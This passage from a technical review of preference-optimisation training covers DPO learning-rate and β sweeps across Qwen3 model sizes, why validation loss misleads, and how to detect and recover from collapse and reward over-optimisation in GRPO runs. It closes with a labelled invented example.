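Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the largest sweep so far, reported in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 comparisons from the Dolci dataset, using AdamW for one epoch. They tested every model at the same nine settings, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4×10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They also tested extra settings specific to each size, with learning rates as low as 8×10⁻⁸ for the largest model and as high as 8×10⁻⁶ for some of the smaller ones.

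They scored each policy on eleven benchmarks. In the four they call chat benchmarks, a language model judges open-ended answers. The other seven are static tests, such as school mathematics and science questions, whose answers a program can check.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart on one chat benchmark, so the best policy should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's whole gain over the starting checkpoint, which was 176 points, and the worst settings ended below that checkpoint. Each setting was trained with only one seed, so small differences may be luck, but luck probably doesn't explain most of a gap this large.

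The best setting depended on the kind of benchmark:

| Parameters | Best for chat: learning rate, β | Best for static tests: learning rate, β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8×10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7 billion | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8×10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4 billion | 4×10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2×10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 4×10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14 billion | 4×10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.02 |

The best learning rate for chat was at least ten times lower for the three larger models than for the two smaller ones. There was no such drop for the static tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was ten times higher for static tests than for chat.

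This table gives limited information about the best β. The lowest β in the grid was 0.01, so the best value may be lower. The 4-billion-parameter model's best chat setting also used the lowest learning rate in its grid, and Mahadik and colleagues tested only one β at that learning rate.

### Validation loss is a poor guide

Picking the run with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons takes little compute, but it was a poor way to find the best setting in tests by Mahadik and colleagues. They measured *regret*, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Across the five model sizes, this method had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. For the smallest model, it picked the worst setting for chat.

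The dependence on β explains only part of this failure. Across learning rates at the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and the average score on all eleven benchmarks was −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67, from the smallest model to the largest. Because the sign changes between model sizes, loss can't guide the choice of learning rate. Each comparison included only a few learning rates, so the individual correlations are rough.

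*Reward accuracy* avoids the problem of scale because it measures only how often the margin is positive. It ranked learning rates almost perfectly at the two smallest model sizes, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. At the three larger sizes, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11, so validating the metric on a small model would not have shown that it was unreliable on a large one.

The likely reason is that held-out comparisons test whether the policy can rank two responses that someone else wrote, while users only see what the policy writes itself. DPO can improve that ranking while lowering the probability of both responses. In an earlier set of runs, for example, Mahadik and colleagues used a search program to choose 20 settings per model size by minimising validation loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest validation loss used a learning rate of 4.7×10⁻⁵ and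 ranked 16th of 18 on the chat benchmarks.

Chat benchmarks ranked the settings more consistently than static tests did. The average rank correlations were 0.47 to 0.84 among chat benchmarks and −0.10 to 0.27 among static tests. Some disagreement is natural because static tests measure different skills, but it means that no single one can stand in for the rest. Two judge models also produced very similar chat rankings for every model except the smallest, where the correlation was −0.27. At that size, the responses may differ too little for a judge to separate the settings.

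### Settings that do not transfer

Teams often tune on a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. In the Qwen3 experiments, the nine shared settings ranked fairly similarly on chat performance across the two smaller models, and also across the three larger ones. But every correlation between a smaller and a larger model was negative, so settings that ranked high on a small model tended to rank low on a large one.

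Settings could transfer badly even between models of similar size. On the average of all benchmarks, the best shared setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion one, with a regret of 0.997. The best setting for the 0.6-billion model transferred much better to the 8-billion one, with a regret of 0.29. Settings did not transfer reliably to Llama models of similar size either.

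Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on Dolci (a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01) was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback, and the best setting on UltraFeedback (4×10⁻⁶ with β = 0.04) was the worst on Dolci.

They attribute this to the preference data, but the length of training also changed. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one epoch took 469 steps instead of 2,031. Under Adam, the total possible movement is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps:

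1×10⁻⁶ × 2,031 ≈ 0.0020 for Dolci, and 4×10⁻⁶ × 469 ≈ 0.0019 for UltraFeedback.

The two products are almost the same, so these models may have needed about the same total movement on both datasets. The argument is rough, because 4×10⁻⁶ was the highest learning rate in the UltraFeedback grid and the best rate could be higher. It also doesn't explain the change in β. Still, anyone who reuses a learning rate should first check how many steps the original run took.

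A larger β may really work better on UltraFeedback. Kruzhilov's runs on that dataset also did better with a β of 0.02 than with 0.01, although the learning rate differed too.

### Smaller studies

Some published work suggests that these settings hardly matter. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy varied by no more than 0.1 percentage points across β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. It was highest at 0.2, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.15 points on the development set of 40,430 question pairs, so this is not evidence that 0.2 is better. Changing the learning rate from 5×10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻⁵ also made little difference.

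The task explains much of this. There are only two answers, so any probability the wrong one loses must go to the right one, whereas in open-ended writing it can go to text that nobody has judged. Accuracy also depends only on which answer is more likely, so a margin of 2 scores the same as a margin of 20.

Feng and Yang's loss has no reference policy, so it is even closer to ordinary supervised training. If p is the probability of the right answer, the margin is log[p/(1 − p)], and at β = 1 the loss is −log p, the standard classification loss. Changing β mostly changes how soon the gradient becomes negligible on answers that are already right.

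| | Kruzhilov | Mahadik and colleagues | Feng and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended responses | Open-ended responses and static tests | Choice between two labels |
| Optimiser in the main sweep | SGD | AdamW | AdamW |
| Parameters trained | LoRA adapter | No adapter listed | All |
| Range of β | 0.0005 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of the settings | 100-fold range in KL divergence | Up to 295 Elo points | About 0.1 points of accuracy |

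The three studies differ in their optimisers and ranges as much as in their tasks, so their results are compatible. Feng and Yang varied β by a factor of 5 with an optimiser that cancels β's effect on step size, whereas Kruzhilov varied it by a factor of 600 with an optimiser that does not. Only the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues resembles the usual way of training a chat model.

Default settings can also work well enough that researchers don't tune them. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the defaults of a popular training library, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, to teach a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rewrite nursing notes. Experts rated the rewritten notes about 14 points higher for accuracy. Most training pairs contrasted polished, expert-checked text with visibly rougher text, so the preference was easy to learn. The result shows that the defaults can be adequate for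 such a task, but not how much better the model would have done with a sweep of β and the learning rate.

Adapters usually need a higher learning rate. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used 2×10⁻⁵ with LoRA, five times the highest rate in Mahadik and colleagues' shared grid. Their results also show why it helps to check the data before tuning. In their legal comparisons, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and real answers about 94. After they added pairs that balanced the lengths, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 61% to 82%, though they also rebalanced the test set.

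The right β also depends on response length, because the margin sums log-probabilities over all tokens. If each token's log-probability rises by 0.1, an 11-token response contributes 1.1 to the margin and a 94-token response contributes 9.4. A β that suits one-sentence answers may therefore be too large for essays, where small changes per token add up to a margin large enough to make the DPO loss small.

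### Stopping poor runs early

A short run on the target model is a better guide to choosing settings than a full run on a different model. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after 600 steps, about 30% of training, with the final ranking on all benchmarks. The correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that ranked first after 600 steps also ranked first at the end, whereas the setting taken from the 1.7-billion-parameter model was nearly the worst.

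Early rankings can still be misleading. In the UltraFeedback runs at 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation for chat was 0.08 after 96 of 469 steps and 0.72 after 144. An early evaluation should therefore remove the clearly bad settings and leave several candidates, especially for large models, where rankings settle more slowly.

Training 12 settings for 30% of a full run takes as much compute as 3.6 full runs, and finishing the best four takes another 2.8, for a total of 6.4 full runs instead of 12. This excludes evaluation, which took 29% of all the computing time in the study.

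Programs that use earlier results to choose each new setting can help if there is enough compute. In simulations based on the finished runs, several of them beat random search when given compute equivalent to about 16 full runs. With the equivalent of two, they did no better than random search because they had barely started using the results of their first trials. A simple grid is good enough for a dozen runs.

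### A selection procedure

The learning rate and β need to be swept together, because the best value of one can depend on the other. For training all of a model's parameters with Adam, a reasonable first grid combines each learning rate from 5×10⁻⁷, 1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶ with each β from 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. These learning rates suit runs of about 2,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step. A run with a quarter as many steps may need rates up to four times higher. For training an adapter, learning rates about ten times higher are a sensible starting guess.

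As in policy-gradient sweeps, runs that stop early should keep the learning-rate schedule of a full-length run. About 30% of the way through training, the developer scores each policy on its intended task and drops the settings that are clearly behind. For a chat model, the developer uses several sets of open-ended prompts and preferably two judges. The developer should also score the starting checkpoint, because some settings make the policy worse than it was before DPO. A few static tests will show whether other skills have declined as chat improved.

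If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the grid needs extending. The top two or three settings then need more seeds and a fresh set of prompts, because the highest score among a dozen single runs is partly luck.

The loss is still useful within a single run. If it stays near ln 2 (0.693) and the KL divergence stays near zero, the policy is hardly learning and needs a higher learning rate, or possibly a larger β with SGD. If the KL divergence is large and the judges prefer the starting checkpoint, the policy has moved too far, and the next run should use a lower learning rate or, with Adam, a larger β. Only the evaluations can show which value of β gives the better policy, because the average margin and the KL divergence measure how far each policy has moved.

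## Recognising collapse and recovering from it

No sweep of settings can rule out collapse, so developers also need to monitor the run closely enough to catch a failure early and find its cause, which takes more than one signal.

| Signal | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out quality, from a judge or answer key separate from the training reward | Whether the policy is really improving | Why it got worse |
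| Average estimated reward | Whether the policy earns more of its training reward | Over-optimisation |
| Spread of rewards within each group | Whether GRPO has real differences to learn from | Whether the reward ranks responses correctly |
| Entropy | Variety in the choice of the next token | Whether differently worded answers say the same thing |
| KL divergence from the reference | How far the policy has moved | Whether the change was an improvement |
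| Gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient | Sudden jumps, or a missing training signal | Steady drift in a bad direction |
| Share of clipped updates | Steps that are too large, or data that are too old | Slow drift over many batches |
| Response length | Padding, or answers that stop too early | Changes in quality at the same length |
| Agreement between the reward estimate and fresh comparisons | Whether the reward is still accurate on current responses | Biases that all the judges share |

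Held-out quality is the most important measure, but small test sets make it very noisy. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 6.7 points with 36 questions and 1.8 points with 500. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

The program should record the reward spread before GRPO rescales it, because afterwards tiny, meaningless differences look like a healthy training signal.

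### Setting thresholds

Verma's book catalogues failures and gives rough thresholds. Verma recommends intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 per token for about 10 steps, treating a KL divergence above about 0.5 as too large, and capping the gradient norm at 1.0. In Verma's experience, the warning signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma's runs used verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs, so these numbers are only a starting point for learned rewards or large systems.

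A choice between two tokens with odds of 98 to 2 has an entropy of 0.10. Verma describes entropy collapse as a slide from about 0.4 (odds of 86 to 14) to below 0.05 (more lopsided than 99 to 1). The KL threshold of 0.5 is strict if the program logs divergence per response and very loose if it logs divergence per token.

Thresholds work much better when they come from healthy runs of the same kind. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) introduced 16 types of fault into 768 runs on simple arithmetic problems, and added 11 healthy runs. Their detector compares signals such as reward, KL divergence, entropy and length with a profile of healthy training. It caught 79% of runs with obvious faults and 59% of those with subtle ones, compared with 12% and 1% without the healthy profile.

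The detector's precision of 99.6% is a poor measure of its false alarm rate because nearly all the runs were faulty. The figures imply one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs, or 9%, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 40%.

A profile can also go out of date. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that when training switched to a new task, an alarm fitted to the old one went off two rounds after performance had peaked. It is therefore sensible to recalibrate thresholds after changing the prompts or refitting the reward.

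### Telling the failures apart

As Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of training operations, the same change in reward or entropy can have different causes. Checking several signals together usually narrows down the cause.

| Failure | Estimated reward | Reward spread within groups | Entropy | KL divergence | Held-out quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Levels off or falls | Near zero | Falls early and stays low | Often jumps | Stalls or falls |
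| Vanishing reward differences | Flat | Near zero | Can stay normal | Nearly stops changing | Flat |
| Sudden divergence | Drops within a few steps | Erratic | Erratic | Shoots up | Drops too |
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Often normal | Often normal | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls |

The first two failures look alike because both remove the spread in rewards. Reading one group of responses is usually enough to tell them apart. If all eight responses are nearly identical, the policy has lost its variety. If they differ but are all right or all wrong, the prompts are too easy or too hard. In the second case, it helps to use larger groups or filter out such prompts. On a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 cuts the share of entirely correct groups from 66% to 44%.

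In Verma's catalogue, entropy collapse typically appears between steps 20 and 50, and vanishing reward differences between steps 30 and 80. A third kind of collapse appears after about 80 stable steps at a constant learning rate and closely resembles the late failure that Kazakov and Javat saw.

Sudden divergence often comes from a configuration error. Verma reports that using GRPO's clip width of 0.2 with GSPO, which needs a far narrower one, makes the loss NaN on the first step. Token-level ratios in mixture-of-experts models can also explode within 50 steps, while the share of clipped updates approaches 100%.

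Over-optimisation can last a long time. Verma mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But a fault in the evaluation, such as a difference in prompt format between training and evaluation, can produce the same pattern. With that mismatch, formatting errors are common in evaluation but absent in training. Rescoring an old checkpoint shows whether the evaluation has changed.

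Some faults barely show in the usual signals. In the experiments with deliberate faults, runs with very noisy advantages looked nearly healthy in reward, KL divergence, entropy and length.

### Defining collapse in numbers

Developers can't wait indefinitely to learn whether a decline is permanent, so Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a numerical rule in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They called a run collapsed when its average reasoning length fell below a threshold, for example 500 tokens on the MATH-500 test, and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

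The table gives the accuracy on MATH-500 of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO for 1,200 steps. Training used verifiable rewards and a bonus for short correct answers, and some runs also had a length penalty on wrong answers.

| Penalty on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,200 | Marked onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first initialisation | 88.6% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 84.4% | None |
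| None, second initialisation | 87.8% | 80.6% | 67.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% | 600 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 65.8% | 600 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 83.8% | 62.8% | 56.0% | 61.8% | 800 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 67.8% | 66.2% | 1,000 |

The same setting was stable with one initialisation and collapsed with the other. Among the penalised runs, the one with the strongest penalty collapsed last, although Lee and colleagues expected stronger penalties to cause earlier collapse on average. They attribute the timing to chance differences early in training. Anyone who had tried each penalty once and stopped at step 600 would have picked the strongest as the safest.

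One run is therefore very weak evidence about a setting. Even one collapse in two runs is consistent with a true collapse rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. If every setting in the table had a 50% chance of collapse, all three penalised runs would collapse by chance one time in eight. The case against the penalty is stronger than this calculation suggests, because other rewards with continuous penalties on wrong answers collapsed too.

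Whether a run counts as collapsed also depends on the definition. The "stable" run ended 4.2 points below its peak, just inside the 5% limit, and its responses were still getting shorter. *Two Clocks* requires accuracy to fall below half of its best value, and none of these runs would have failed under that rule. It also matters which tokens are counted, since every run still averaged more than 800 tokens in total at its marked onset.

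When the reward is learned, a team could define collapse as three consecutive evaluations with a judge's score more than two standard errors below its best. Choosing the rule before training keeps the team's hopes for a run from influencing whether they decide it has collapsed.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What it can fix | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint | Damage to the policy | The cause, so the same failure may recur |
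| Lower the learning rate | Divergence, and collapse from large steps | A wrong reward, or prompts that give no signal |
| Tighten the clip or raise β | Large jumps, or drift away from the reference | A wrong reward; a tighter clip may also hold back rare tokens |
| Refit the reward | Over-optimisation | An unstable optimiser |
| Stop and keep the best checkpoint | Further damage and wasted computing time | Everything else |

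Changing the settings automatically is risky. Zhang and colleagues had a language model diagnose their faulty runs and edit the training configuration. The fault score improved in only 46% of cases, and in only 27% of those with optimisation faults such as entropy collapse or an exploding KL divergence. The median case got slightly worse. Pausing the run and alerting someone is a safer automatic response.

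#### When to stop

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two consecutive declines in a held-out score and keeping the best checkpoint. It tests this rule in a simulation, without training a language model. In 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, quality peaked partway through and then fell, while in the rest it kept improving.

The rule caught 99% of the over-optimised jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the rest. Stopping jobs when the training loss levelled off caught 38% and wrongly stopped 25%. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time when jobs were evaluated after every 5% of training, but under 1% when they were evaluated after every 30%.

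Real runs will probably produce more false alarms than the simulation did, because quality often levels off in real runs, while the simulation's healthy jobs kept improving. If only noise moves the score, three consecutive scores will be in falling order one time in six, so over ten evaluations on a plateau, the rule would stop the run 77% of the time. Requiring the last score to be two standard errors below the best would prevent most of these false alarms.

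#### Going back to a checkpoint

Automatic rollback is an old idea. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, trained simulated robots for 30 episodes at a time, then tested the policy for 20 episodes. They compared the results with those of every earlier checkpoint using

s = the share of all 20 × 20 pairs in which the current policy's episode scored higher.

If s fell below 0.1 for any checkpoint, training went back to the one with the smallest s.

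Rollback helped DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, recover quickly when its learning rate was twice the recommended value. When all the settings varied at random between 50% and 150% of their usual values, rollback improved DDPG on five of six robots and made little difference to TD3, a more stable algorithm.

The threshold of 0.1 catches only large drops. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average must fall by about 1.8 standard deviations before s reaches 0.1. The formula also fails for right-or-wrong scores, because it counts ties as losses. Two policies that are both right 90% of the time have s = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which would trigger a rollback. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this.

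These robots had a true reward to test against. With a learned reward, rollback needs scores from a separate judge.

A useful checkpoint includes Adam's averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data, and the versions of the reward and reference models. Restarting from it with the prompts in a different order takes little compute and helps diagnose a failure. If the failure returns at about the same point, the settings are a more likely cause than one unlucky batch.

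#### Removing part of the gradient

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents Alpha-Stabler, a method meant to prevent collapse without returning the model to an earlier state. The method monitors the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

During the first 50 updates, the program finds the directions in which the original model's activations vary most. The top 10% of these directions form the *principal subspace*. The program then compares the current policy's activations with the original model's on the same text and computes

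intrusion = squared size of the change inside the principal subspace / squared size of the whole change.

A change in random directions would give an intrusion of about 10%. Intrusion stayed well below that in stable training, but in runs that later collapsed, it rose and became erratic before scores visibly fell.

The warm-up also sets a warning threshold for each layer. If smoothed intrusion stays above it for several checks, the program removes the part of the gradient that lies in the principal subspace. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and its first coordinate lies in that subspace, training would use (0, 4). The program restores the full gradient once intrusion drops below a second, lower threshold.

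Training without this control eventually collapsed at every learning rate that Cai and colleagues tested, while training with it reached similar final scores at all of them. Removing random directions instead did little better than no control. Delaying the control lowered the scores. Keeping it on throughout training worked as well as waiting for the alarm to trigger it, so the alarm may not be necessary.

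All these experiments used verifiable rewards, and Cai and colleagues say they have not tested the idea on RLHF. There is also no particular reason to expect the alarm to detect over-optimisation.

### An invented run, from warning to repair

In this invented example, a team trains a chat model with GRPO against a learned reward. At each evaluation, separate judges compare its responses with the starting model's on 400 prompts, so the win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

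| Step | Estimated reward | Entropy | KL per response | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 4 | 210 | 61% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 9 | 230 | 67% |
| 250 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 13 | 260 | 68% |
| 300 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 19 | 310 | 64% |
| 350 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 27 | 370 | 58% |

The first warning comes at step 300, when the responses have become much longer and the win rate has dropped by 4 points. That drop could be noise, so the team continues. By step 350 the win rate is 10 points below its best, about three standard errors of the difference, and the team pauses the run.

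**Diagnosis.** Entropy is far above 0.10, and the reward spread, gradient norm and share of clipped updates have barely changed. This makes entropy collapse, vanishing reward differences and sudden divergence unlikely. The team rescores the step-200 checkpoint and gets 66%, so the evaluation still works. The remaining possible cause is over-optimisation.

To test this, the judges compare 200 new pairs of responses from step 350. The reward model agrees with them on 56%, down from 71% on responses from step 200. In 70 of the 88 disagreements, it scores the longer response higher. The reward model has probably learned to overrate length.

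**Repair.** The team goes back to step 200. Step 250 had a slightly higher win rate, but the difference is well within the noise, and the earlier policy has moved less. From there, the team tries three repairs separately, plus an unchanged control. The refit adds 1,000 new comparisons to the old ones and changes nothing else. Each branch runs with the same two seeds, and the table gives the averages.

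| Change | KL at step 350 | Win rate at step 350 | KL at step 500 | Win rate at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59% | 44 | 48% |
| Half the learning rate | 15 | 67% | 26 | 60% |
| Double β | 13 | 67% | 15 | 66% |
| Refitted reward | 24 | 73% | 33 | 75% |

The control run declines again, so the original failure was not just bad luck. Halving the learning rate only delays the decline, since the win rate is again about 60% when the KL divergence reaches 26. Doubling β stops the decline but brings no improvement. With the refitted reward, the policy keeps improving well past the KL divergence at which the old reward failed.

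The team keeps the new reward and then tests doubling β. The win rate falls to 70%, so the team restores the old value. If it had refitted the reward and doubled β together, it would have measured a win rate of 70% and might have attributed part of the gain to β.

The four branches took 2,400 steps, nearly seven times as many as the original run. A team with less computing time could run only the control and the refit, because the fresh comparisons had already suggested that the reward was the problem.
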